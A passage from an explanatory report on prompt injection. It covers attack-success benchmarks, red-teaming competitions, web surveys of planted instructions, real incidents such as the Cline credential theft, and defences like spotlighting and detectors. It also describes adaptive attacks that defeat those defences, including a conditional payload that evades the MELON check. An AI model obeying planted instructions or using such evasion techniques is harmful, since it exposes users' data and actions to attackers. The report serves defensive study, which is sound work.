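Results also vary by chance. One set of attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 64 of 160 trials on one run and 51 of 160 on another, though nothing had changed between the runs. A gap of a few percentage points between two models may therefore be due to chance.

### The 2023 test of 36 applications

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) describe an early test of commercial products in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*. They first tried known attack wordings on ten applications and had only partial success, on two of them. Some applications treated whatever the user typed, including commands, as material to analyse. Others accepted only certain formats, or took so long over their several steps that no result appeared. Some of the apparent successes were also doubtful, because two chatbots were counted as compromised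 for answering a simple factual question, which is normal behaviour for a chatbot.

The researchers then built HouYi, a program that infers an application's purpose from its replies, writes an attack to suit it and revises the attack after each response. The attacks aimed to extract the developer's instructions or to use the application's model for free. HouYi succeeded on 31 of 36 applications. Ten vendors confirmed the findings, including Notion, whose product has millions of users.

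Liu and colleagues call this an 86.1 per cent success rate, but it is the share of applications in which an attack succeeded, not the share of attempts that worked. The study tested only direct prompt injections, excluding content planted in outside sources. The figure is weak evidence about today's models or indirect attacks. The contrast with the ten-application trial is still useful, because a team that had tried only the known wordings would have thought most of these products safe.

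### Public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their policies. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Indirect attacks succeeded more often than direct ones. For breaches of confidentiality, the success rate was 29.8 per cent for indirect attacks and 7.8 per cent for direct ones. When the organisers replayed a subset of the attacks, a single query produced between 20 and 60 per cent of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and ten queries produced close to 100 per cent in most models. The attacks also worked on models that hadn't been in the competition.

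A later competition covered only indirect attacks. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several laboratories and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, He, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models across 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3.2 per cent. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

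In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, an account of the results for Gray Swan, Dziemian (2026) explains that the test was whether an attacker could hijack an agent without the user noticing. This goal was stricter than in most tests. A test that also counted hijacks the user would notice would presumably have given higher rates.

The success rate per attempt can also make a competition's result look less serious than it is. The average participant made about 586 attempts and succeeded 19 times, so most attempts were experiments toward a working attack. An attacker with a working payload can send it to many targets without repeating the failures.

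New attacks soon make old results outdated, so Gray Swan now repeats the competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds in late 2025 and early 2026, then in April, June, July and August. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week contest with cash prizes for attacks on production agents (the software customers use, including the model inside it).

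### What the laboratories report

Gray Swan turns attacks from its competitions into a fixed benchmark, keeping those that worked on many models. The September 2026 version has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, all aimed at serious harm such as stealing data or making unwanted payments. Anthropic published these results for three of its models, showing how often an attacker would find a working attack within a given number of attempts:

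| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The averages combine success rates that differ by kind of work. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 within fifteen attempts in 4.1 per cent of cases when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3 per cent when it wrote code and 0.0 per cent when it called tools.

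Opus 5 had scored better in July, when Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 2.0 per cent within fifteen attempts. Gray Swan then added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the test. Anthropic also began to require its standard blocking filters during outside tests, and these sometimes pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1's September score and Opus 5's July score therefore come from different tests.

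In the September results, the success rates within fifteen attempts for attacks on other companies' models were mostly between 24 and 53 per cent. The lowest was 9.2 per cent, for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gray Swan tested these models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards, so the figures can't be used to rank the models.

The ranking of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models by resistance to prompt injection can depend on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the results that OpenAI added to its system card in August. In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, attacks succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against Sol, 3.32 per cent against Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna. The July version of Gray Swan's benchmark reversed that order, with success rates within fifteen attempts of 20.0 per cent for Sol, 30.4 for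 Terra and 43.9 for Luna. Direct attacks by GPT-Red on Sol succeeded only about 0.05 per cent of the time, so a headline about "prompt injection" could accurately report any of several very different rates.

Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks can give "a false sense of security", and it also uses Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which produced the 9.26 per cent figure for Fable 5.1. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the new one. An attacker who could practise on Fable 5.1 itself might therefore do better. But real attackers rarely know the target's set-up so well, and 200 attempts might get them noticed.

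Shade's success rate against Opus 5 also changed between the two cards. In July, it succeeded in 0.56 per cent of attempts and 13 of 40 scenarios. In September, with the same numbers of attempts and scenarios, it succeeded in 2.68 per cent of attempts and 27 of the 40 scenarios. Some of the rise may come from the requests passed to Opus 4.8, against which the attack success rate was 7.03 per cent in July.

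### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A product team needs to turn a rate per attempt into the chance that something goes wrong at least once. Let $p$ be the probability that one attempt succeeds, and suppose the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. All $n$ attempts then fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, and at least one succeeds with probability

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

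If $p$ is 1 per cent and $n$ is 100, the chance that every attempt fails is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. The attacker therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
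| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

An attacker can spread the attempts across many people. If an attacker sends one email to 10,000 users of an assistant and each copy has a 0.1 per cent chance of working, the expected number of victims is 10. This average holds even if the attempts aren't independent.

Teams also need to know what a clean result means. If no attack succeeds in 100 independent trials, the true rate could still be well above zero. To find the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, set the chance of seeing no success to 5 per cent and solve for $p$:

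$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an attack fails in all of 100 independent trials, the upper limit on its true success rate is about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At any higher rate, there would be more than a 95 per cent chance that at least one of the 100 trials would succeed. An attacker who made another 100 attempts at a 3 per cent rate would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the limit to 0.1 per cent, a team would need about 3,000 independent trials without a success.

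Anthropic tested Opus 5 in a browser against professional red-teamers' attacks, with ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. None succeeded when Anthropic switched on "auto mode", its strongest set of safeguards. The news site The Decoder headlined its story *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But attempts at the same scenario are much alike, and if each scenario counts as a single trial, the limit is 2.3 per cent of scenarios. Even that figure applies only to scenarios like the ones Anthropic chose.

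### Where independence fails

The formula assumes that $p$ is the same for every attempt, but some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 10 per cent of the time in half of a test's scenarios and never in the rest. The average rate is 5 per cent, for which the formula gives a 99 per cent chance of success within 100 attempts. But the attack can succeed in at most 50 per cent of the scenarios.

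Opus 5's results for operating a computer through the screen follow this pattern closely. In July, Shade made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios without Anthropic's extra safeguards and succeeded 0.54 per cent of the time. If that rate had applied to every scenario, at least one attempt should have succeeded in about nine of them. Instead, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, where the rate was about 7.5 per cent.

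The formula's error grows with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. Given the first figure, the formula predicts 38 per cent for ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99 per cent for 100.

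Repeated attacks can also succeed more often than they would if each attempt were independent. Rahman and Kim calculated how often at least one of several different paraphrases would work. The chance was 52 per cent with one paraphrase, 82 per cent with two and 96 per cent with three, whereas the formula for independent attempts gives 77 per cent for two and 89 per cent for three. An attacker who drops each failed wording and tries another is more likely to reach an effective one than someone who picks at random from the same wordings each time. Schmotz and colleagues found a similar benefit from variety in their tests of malicious skills. They ran each plainly harmful instruction five times, changing the skill, the line where the instruction appeared and the user's task. For most models, more than half of the instructions worked at least once.

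Attempts on different users may also be linked. If everyone runs the same assistant on the same model, a payload that works on one inbox will probably work on many others. The average number of victims is the same as if the attempts were independent, but an attack usually succeeds against either very few users or a great many. An attacker can test the payload on their own account first and send it only if it works.

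These failures make the formula a rough guide. It's useful for showing a team that a small success rate can add up over repeated attempts, but it doesn't reliably predict what a particular attacker will achieve against a particular product. To estimate that, a team can measure success at 1, 10 and 100 attempts and list the results for each scenario, so that an average doesn't hide a weak spot.

### What a low score supports

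A low score is good evidence that a system resists the kinds of attack in the test. A lower score is even better evidence that one version is more resistant than another, if both faced the same attacks under the same conditions. In the July tests without extra safeguards, for example, Opus 5 scored lower than Opus 4.8 at coding (0.56 against 7.03 per cent), at operating a computer (0.54 against 7.14) and in the browser (3.70 against 31.5), and three large differences in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance.

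The same July results show why a score for one kind of work shouldn't be used to judge another. The attack success rate against Claude Mythos 5 was 0.45 per cent in coding and 29.7 per cent in the browser. The two tests used different attackers, which may explain part of the difference, but a company that bought a browser agent based on the coding score would have greatly underestimated the risk.

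Benchmarks also omit whole classes of attack. Zhang and colleagues point out that most still use instructions that divert the agent to a different task, so a good score is little evidence that an agent would resist the false refund policy or the doctored invoice total. Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that persist in memory from one session to another. A single author classified the papers, and the search excluded much industry work. Even so, good results in single-session tests are weak evidence that an assistant with a memory is secure.

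A model's score also doesn't determine how a finished product will behave. When Rahman and Kim tried their attacks on the ChatGPT product, the secret leaked in none of 48 valid trials, although the strongest attacks had worked every time on GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. They couldn't tell which part of the product made the difference. By the earlier calculation, this result is still consistent with an attack success rate of up to about 6 per cent. A product can also be more vulnerable than its model's score suggests if its developer gives the model riskier tools or more untrusted content than the testers did.

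TechRepublic stresses that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in a live product. To estimate that probability, a team would also need to know how often its application meets hostile text. A laboratory test can't measure this because the testers plant an attack in every trial. How much harm a breach would do is a separate question. A 1 per cent success rate might be tolerable for an assistant that can only spoil a summary, but not for one that can send out a company's payroll.

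## How often attacks happen outside the laboratory

In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, released a new edition of its list of the ten most serious risks for LLM-integrated applications. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running. If OWASP had ranked the risks by recorded incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Either most attacks go unrecorded or they seldom happen.

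### How OWASP ranked the risks

OWASP based earlier editions entirely on the judgment of practitioners. For 2026, it also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports a description of the method by the project's founder, Steve Wilson. The team built classifiers to process the records, 6,639 of which had enough detail to sort. It then gave the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one-quarter, because a single noisy year of data could otherwise override the judgment of hundreds of people. The incident data could still move a risk up or down when it differed widely from the vote.

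Prompt injection therefore ranks first mostly because of the vote. The ranking is good evidence of what people who defend these applications worry about, but weak evidence of how often attacks happen.

OWASP explains the gap as a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) goes further and concludes from the low count that the defences are working. Invicti sells security testing tools, and its conclusion doesn't follow, because the count would be just as low if few attackers had tried. Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive information, yet that risk came second in the final ranking, and the vote and the incident data agreed on it. A defence effect would therefore have to be much stronger for injection than for leaks, which is possible but can't be established from the incident data.

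OWASP (2026) describes the records as "thousands of real-world AI security incidents", but a vulnerability database lists flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. A flaw like EchoLeak can be listed with no known victims.

A real attack may be recorded under the name of its result. Suppose a planted email makes an assistant send out a payroll file. Someone sorting the records could reasonably file this under "sensitive information disclosure" or under "excessive agency", OWASP's name for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. The standard formats for public advisories also have no field for whether a language model was involved. The incident count could therefore be too high or too low, and nobody can tell which from the total.

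### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a program to search about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. The sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

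The search found 27,860 matches, many of them in tutorials and news stories about prompt injection. Google had the same problem with a similar search. Khodayari and colleagues grouped matches that shared the same wording and position on the page, inspected them to see whether each was addressed to a machine, and kept 12,075. Another 3,312 came from Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

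Only the Common Crawl part can be used to estimate how common injections are, because the researchers had queried the other two services specifically for pages with injections. In Common Crawl, 9,676 pages contained at least one injection, or about eight in every million. Injections appeared on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or one in 87,000.

There are also far more injections than people writing them. Fifty-four templates account for 95 per cent of the total, and one of these, which asks for a story on a given subject, appeared 1,463 times on only two hosts. Khodayari and colleagues found year-old copies of 8,620 of the pages in the Internet Archive, and about two-thirds of those copies already contained an injection.

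### Who wrote the injections, and why

In the attacks that researchers demonstrate, an outsider usually plants text where someone else's assistant will read it. On the web, however, 78.4 per cent of the injections came from the sites' own operators. Another 20.1 per cent were in material that sites host for others, such as job adverts, and 1.4 per cent were in comments and other user contributions.

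Two of the researchers read the injections in groups and inferred what each was for. One injection could have several aims, so the figures add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system's work | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or other content from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI bot | 3,096 | 245 |
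| Override instructions, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Thousands of these injections are defensive. Site owners use them to forbid AI companies to train on their pages, or to spot automated submissions by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a particular word. Most target scrapers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk, though a person's own assistant may read the same text.

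Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but the line between offence and defence is hard to draw. Nearly all the disruptive injections are instructions to produce useless output, and the most common template in the whole collection is an instruction to produce random numbers. A site owner who plants one to spoil a scraper's results probably regards it as self-defence. The more dangerous disruptive injections, which contain a command to delete a database or wipe a computer, number 157.

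Attacks like the doctored CV also occur outside the laboratory, where 48 injections on 23 hosts promoted a job candidate. Data theft, the harm researchers demonstrate most often, was rare, with only 13 cases. Most were direct requests for the system prompt or for secrets in the context, and none used the preparatory steps that got data out of Copilot.

### Whether the planted text works

To test whether models follow such text, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different injections at random, each with a page that contained it. They gave each page to 13 models in four formats, asked for a summary, and checked all 5,200 responses by hand. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 responses, or 1.6 per cent.

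Models complied 3.9 per cent of the time when they received a page as plain text, with all its code removed. The rate fell to 1.1 per cent when the code was left in, perhaps because the code shows that a passage was hidden from human readers. The smallest models complied most often, at 8.0 per cent on plain text. The two closed-source models complied in 5 of 800 trials across all formats.

Some of the low rates overstate how well the models resisted injection. In the format that reproduced the server's whole response, models complied only 0.2 per cent of the time, but 25.8 per cent of the trials ended in an error, mainly because the page was too long for the model. In six cases, the model pointed out the malicious instruction but still followed it.

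These trials and the prevalence figure together suggest, very roughly, that an assistant built on a small model and reading random pages as plain text would find an injection on about eight pages in a million and follow about 8 per cent of those injections. It would therefore follow about one injection per 1.5 million pages, and most of those would be instructions to produce something like random numbers.

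That estimate is a poor guide to the risk from a determined attacker. Assistants don't read pages at random, and an attacker can try to put a page where an assistant will find it. The models in these trials could only write a summary, so the results don't show what an agent with tools would have done. Site owners also wrote most of the text for any machine that might read it, whereas the attacks with high success rates in laboratory tests were often tailored to a particular model or task.

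### What a search for phrases misses

About 99 per cent of the injections tried to replace the model's task outright. Khodayari and colleagues see this as good news for defenders, who can start by looking for that pattern. But they searched for phrases typical of such injections, so they would naturally find mostly that kind. The Gemini calendar attack and the false refund policy needed none of the usual phrases, so the search could have missed pages worded like them.

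The search would also miss text in images, disguised wording and most injections in languages other than English. A site can show an injection only to AI agents and serve Common Crawl a clean page. Most importantly, the archive contains no inboxes, calendars or company files, where attackers would have planted text for the attacks on Gemini and Copilot. Khodayari and colleagues therefore present their count as a lower bound.

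### What security companies report

Several companies have reported prompt injections they found in use. Google searched Common Crawl for known patterns and, according to SecurityWeek, used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false alarms. It found pranks, attempts to turn AI agents away, search-engine promotion, helpful guidance for AI systems, and some malicious attacks. A few sites tried to make a visitor's AI assistant delete all the files on the visitor's computer, but Google thought this was unlikely to work. Google mostly saw individual site authors who seemed to be experimenting or joking and did not use the advanced methods described in recent research.

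Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes a figure from Google's post that sounds more alarming, a 32 per cent rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Khodayari and colleagues point out that Google didn't estimate how common injections are on the web, and something very rare is still very rare after a 32 per cent rise. The increase is still worth watching because Google repeated the same scan on successive versions of the archive, and few other measurements cover more than one date.

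Security companies can also use telemetry, the data that their products and sensors send back. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, used it to find what it calls its first observed case of text planted to get an advert past an AI reviewer. Forcepoint's researchers likewise found live payloads on public websites, although Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* indicates that they too relied on familiar override phrases.

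Zscaler's two cases look more like ordinary crime. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes one site that posed as software documentation to run a payment scam and another that impersonated a cryptocurrency service. The attackers manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find the pages, then hid instructions where human visitors wouldn't see them. An average over random pages can't reflect this risk, since one well-placed page may reach more agents than thousands of obscure ones.

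Palo Alto Networks, Forcepoint and Zscaler sell protection against the kind of attack they describe, so they have reason to stress the threat. Palo Alto Networks also contributed to the OWASP list, and the four new sponsors in OWASP's announcement include companies that sell security for AI systems. Google sells security products too, but it also makes an assistant that attackers target, so it has reasons both to stress the threat and to play it down. The malicious pages are presumably real, and other researchers can check any that the companies identify. They are weaker evidence of how often attacks happen, because a company chooses which cases to publish and its customers aren't a random sample of AI users.

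A live malicious page also proves that someone is attempting an attack, but not that any agent has followed the page's instructions and paid the scammer.

### Incidents with victims

There are few public cases in which an attack clearly reached victims. One of the best documented involves Cline, an open-source coding agent. Its maintainers had set up an AI system to sort the bug reports that anyone could file on the project's GitHub page. In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that malicious instructions in a report's title could make this system run commands, and that an attacker could then steal the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline.

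Eight days later, somebody used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline. It was available for about eight hours, and people downloaded it about 4,000 times. The added code installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on their computers without their permission. According to Khan, another party had found the test version of the attack and used it against Cline. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so the known damage was slight, but the attacker could have used the same access to deliver malware.

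A prompt injection harmed Cline's users even though none of their own assistants had read it. An incident database could easily list the case as a stolen credential or a compromised package and leave out the injection that led to the theft.

An attack on users of Nx, a tool for building software, did more damage but is harder to classify. In August 2025, attackers published tampered versions of Nx that stole developers' credentials and posted them publicly on GitHub. The malware also looked for AI coding tools on the victim's computer and prompted them to find files worth stealing. This wasn't an indirect injection, because the attackers were already running a program on the machine and used it to instruct the AI tools directly. Some lists of prompt injection incidents might still include it because it used a hostile prompt against real victims, and with so few cases, that choice makes a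 large difference to the count.

EchoLeak and the calendar attack don't belong on such a list at all, because they were researchers' demonstrations.

### Undercounted or overstated

The record probably misses many attacks. A successful injection can leave the user with a normal-looking answer, as those in Gray Swan's competition did. A victim who later discovers a data leak may be unable to trace it to one sentence in an old email. If the company does trace it, it may fix the fault without telling anyone. The web searches also miss attacks that arrive in private messages or use unfamiliar wording.

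There is a case that the threat is overstated. Most of the text the searches found came from site owners, much of it was defensive or pointless, and models rarely obeyed it. People who work on prompt injection voted it the top risk, and companies that sell defences supply much of the news about it. Criminals may also have easier ways to steal, such as sending someone a fake login page. If attacks were causing large losses, more than a handful of clear public cases would probably have emerged by now, even with poor records.

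These arguments are partly about different attacks. The web measurements are fairly strong evidence that crude, untargeted injections seldom do harm, but they provide almost no evidence about emails written for one company's assistant, and nobody has published a count of those. The small number of publicly known victims puts some limit on how common easily noticed attacks can be, but data theft that goes unnoticed could be far more common. The situation may also be changing, as Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are now developing tools for these attacks.

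The companies that run assistants could settle much of this by publishing how many documents their products read, how many they flagged as attacks, and how many of the flagged attacks had already caused a tool call. If OWASP is right about the effect of defences, the products should be blocking many attacks. If they are blocking few, then probably few people are trying, provided the companies also checked a sample of unflagged documents for attacks the filters missed.

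Without waiting for the companies, researchers could set up decoy assistants with ordinary-looking inboxes and fake credentials that raise an alarm when anyone uses them. Some decoys would have strong defences and others none. Many more thefts from the undefended decoys would suggest that the defences work, while few attempts on either kind would support the view that the threat is overstated. Researchers would learn less from decoys about attacks on particular companies, because an attacker who has studied a real target has no reason to write to a fake one.

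Investigators could also improve the records by listing each incident's cause separately from its result. A leak that began with a planted email would then count as both an injection and a leak. OWASP could re-sort its 6,639 records this way to see whether prompt injection remains outside the top ten.

Finally, someone could measure how many injections the phrase searches miss by running a detector based on machine learning on a random sample of a few million pages. Khodayari and colleagues considered such detectors, but running them on more than a billion pages would have taken too much computation. At eight pages per million, a phrase search would find only a few dozen injections in the sample. If the detector found several hundred and human reviewers confirmed them, the published count would be far too low.

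## What defences can and cannot promise

Developers have to choose defences without knowing how many attacks their applications will face. Some defences provide resistance, which lowers the chance that the model follows a planted instruction. These include marking untrusted content, training the model to rank instructions by source, and screening text for attacks. Other defences provide containment, which limits what the model can do if it follows a planted instruction. Developers can do this by giving the model fewer tools and privileges, separating the component that reads untrusted text from the one that acts, fixing where data may go, or requiring a person to approve the model's actions.

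Resistance makes a successful attack less likely but can't rule one out. Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that catching 99 per cent of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the other 1 per cent. Containment can rule out a particular outcome, provided that an ordinary program enforces the rule against it and the rule is correct. For example, an assistant with no way to send email can't send one, whatever it reads. An injected instruction could still make it write a false summary, and only resistance reduces that risk.

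### How spotlighting works

Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can more easily tell it from the developer's instructions. As Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) describe in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, the application first transforms the untrusted text. It then adds a note to the system prompt that describes the transformation and tells the model never to follow instructions in text transformed this way.

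The simplest transformation, delimiting, puts a symbol before and after the document. Datamarking puts a symbol between words throughout the text, so a line in a CV such as "Led a team of five" becomes "Led^a^team^of^five". Encoding rewrites the whole document in a scheme such as base64, as a string of letters and digits that a capable model can decode.

Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested all three on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing a variation on one simple payload that told the model to forget its task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents, delimiters cut the attack success rate by about half, datamarking cut it from roughly 50 per cent to 3.1 per cent, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did not measurably reduce the model's performance on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5-Turbo perform much worse because the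 model decoded the text badly, but GPT-4 handled encoded text well.

These payloads were crude, and Hines and colleagues describe stronger attacks. An attacker who learns the delimiters can write them into the payload and appear to close the untrusted section early, so they advise against using delimiters. A payload without spaces would escape the simple form of datamarking. They suggest generating a new random marker for each request and inserting it at random places. If the marker has $k$ characters drawn from a set of $N$, an attacker has a $1/N^k$ chance of guessing it, or one in 3.2 million for five characters from a set of 20. The marker is therefore hard to forge, but the model can still follow instructions in a correctly marked payload.

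Hines and colleagues say they don't clearly understand why spotlighting helps. In the tests reported in Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the markers worked mainly by breaking familiar attack phrases into unfamiliar tokens, which made the model less likely to react to them. If this is the main reason spotlighting helps, it disrupts certain wordings without making the model better at distinguishing text by its source.

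Hines and colleagues compare prompt injection to a problem in early telephone networks, which sent control signals and callers' voices down the same line. Engineers moved the signals to separate frequencies, which stopped accidental interference, but hobbyists learned to imitate the tones and made free long-distance calls. Phone companies later moved the signals to a separate channel. Spotlighting resembles the use of separate frequencies, because it marks untrusted text but still sends it to the model in the same prompt as the instructions.

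### Training and screening

Training methods such as StruQ and SecAlign try to teach the model the boundary between instructions and data, which spotlighting describes in the prompt. Their success depends on how well the training examples cover the attacks the model later faces. Rahman and Kim tested a SecAlign model on the reworded web pages that had worked against GPT-4o, and it still leaked the secret in 32.5 per cent of trials.

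They also found that changing the wording of a written rule can make it fail. A policy that forbade GPT-4o to disclose the secret "in any form" cut leaks from 31.9 per cent to zero. When they removed the catch-all phrase and left a list of specific forbidden behaviours, leaks rose to 48.8 per cent.

Screening uses a second model, the detector, to check the main model's input or output and flag text that looks like an attack. Developers can add a detector without retraining anything, and it gives them a record of attempts. It can work very well on attacks not designed to evade it. One detector caught all of Rahman and Kim's reworded attacks and raised no false alarms, but those attacks were reworded to persuade the agent, not to evade detection. David C warns against filters that search for known bad phrases and against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

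A detector can recognise an attack too late to stop it. In 2026, researchers at Salt Labs tested Manus, an AI agent that users can connect to their Gmail accounts. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, Manus recognised a plainly worded malicious email and warned its owner. The researchers noticed that the agent had already begun to follow the email when the safeguard interrupted it. They then sent harmless test code in an unusual disguise. Manus ran the code on its server while trying to decode the message, and warned the owner only afterwards.

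The company has since fixed the flaw. A detector has to finish its check before the agent acts on the text, and decoding a message can itself be an action. If Manus had decoded the email in a component that couldn't run code, the warning's lateness would have mattered much less.

### What happened when attackers adapted

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported adaptive attacks on twelve published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences' developers had claimed attack success rates near zero, but they had tested against fixed sets of attacks or weak automated attacks.

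In each of their automated attacks, a program proposes a payload, runs it against the defended system, scores the result and uses the score to choose what to try next. In one version, a language model rewrites the most promising payloads. In another, reinforcement learning also trains the attacking model. The researchers also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked 40 combinations of defence, model and task.

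| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| Wording of the prompt | Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Wording of the prompt | RPO (against jailbreaks) | 98% |
| Training | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | 100% |
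| Detection | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Over 90% each |
| Detection | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| Hidden test | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2 per cent. The rates in the table come from different benchmarks, so readers can't use them to rank the defences. The human contestants beat every challenge. On a subset of scenarios also given to the automated search, the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent.

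The attack on MELON is an example of adapting to a defence. MELON reruns the agent with a dummy summarisation task and treats any tool call that recurs as a sign of planted text. The automated attacker bypassed this check with a conditional payload, in which it instructed any system that was only summarising the text to ignore the malicious part.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets and plenty of feedback, including the detectors' confidence scores. A stranger who emails someone else's assistant doesn't see such scores, though an attacker can sometimes practise on a personal account. The study's spotlighting result is weaker evidence about randomised datamarking, because the study describes a version that uses delimiters, which Hines and colleagues had already advised against. Even so, the study's other results give little reason to expect much from datamarking.

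### Replies from 2026

Later tests mostly confirm that fixed attacks make defences look better than they are, but the size of the gap varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive one. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7 per cent for fixed attacks and 41.8 per cent for adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. On another model, the gap was 11.5 points. Both gaps are much smaller than those Nasr and colleagues found, perhaps because the attackers were weaker.

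Some developers have narrowed their claims. *RAISED* (2026) presents a training method and claims robustness only to fixed attacks. Its developers also tested the method against an automated adaptive attacker, but in most set-ups the attacker never succeeded and so had nothing to learn from. They decided that a failed attack run is not evidence of robustness and left the result out of their claims.

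Others hope to combine detectors. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that an attacker will find it harder to evade several signals at once if the signals work by independent mechanisms. Examples of such signals are where a text came from and whether different models disagree about it. Nasr and colleagues had got past stacked detectors, but those were classifiers built in much the same way. The argument for independent signals is plausible, but it needs a test against an attacker who knows about all of them.

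Models themselves have also improved. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested recent models against automated attackers, and none resisted every attack. The most robust, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87 per cent of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times and 66 per cent when the attacker had the full budget.

The difference between 87 and 66 per cent shows that resistance makes an attacker make more attempts. Resistance should also stop most of the crude text that searches of the web have found. The extra attempts can also help defenders notice an attack. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, and failed calls may appear in the logs before one succeeds.

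### Lowering the model's privileges

Nasr and colleagues' results provide little evidence about containment, because none of the twelve defences they tested separates components or reduces privileges. Designers who use containment assume that an attacker can get the model to obey. David C advises designers to imagine the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, then limit those tools with safeguards that don't rely on an LLM.

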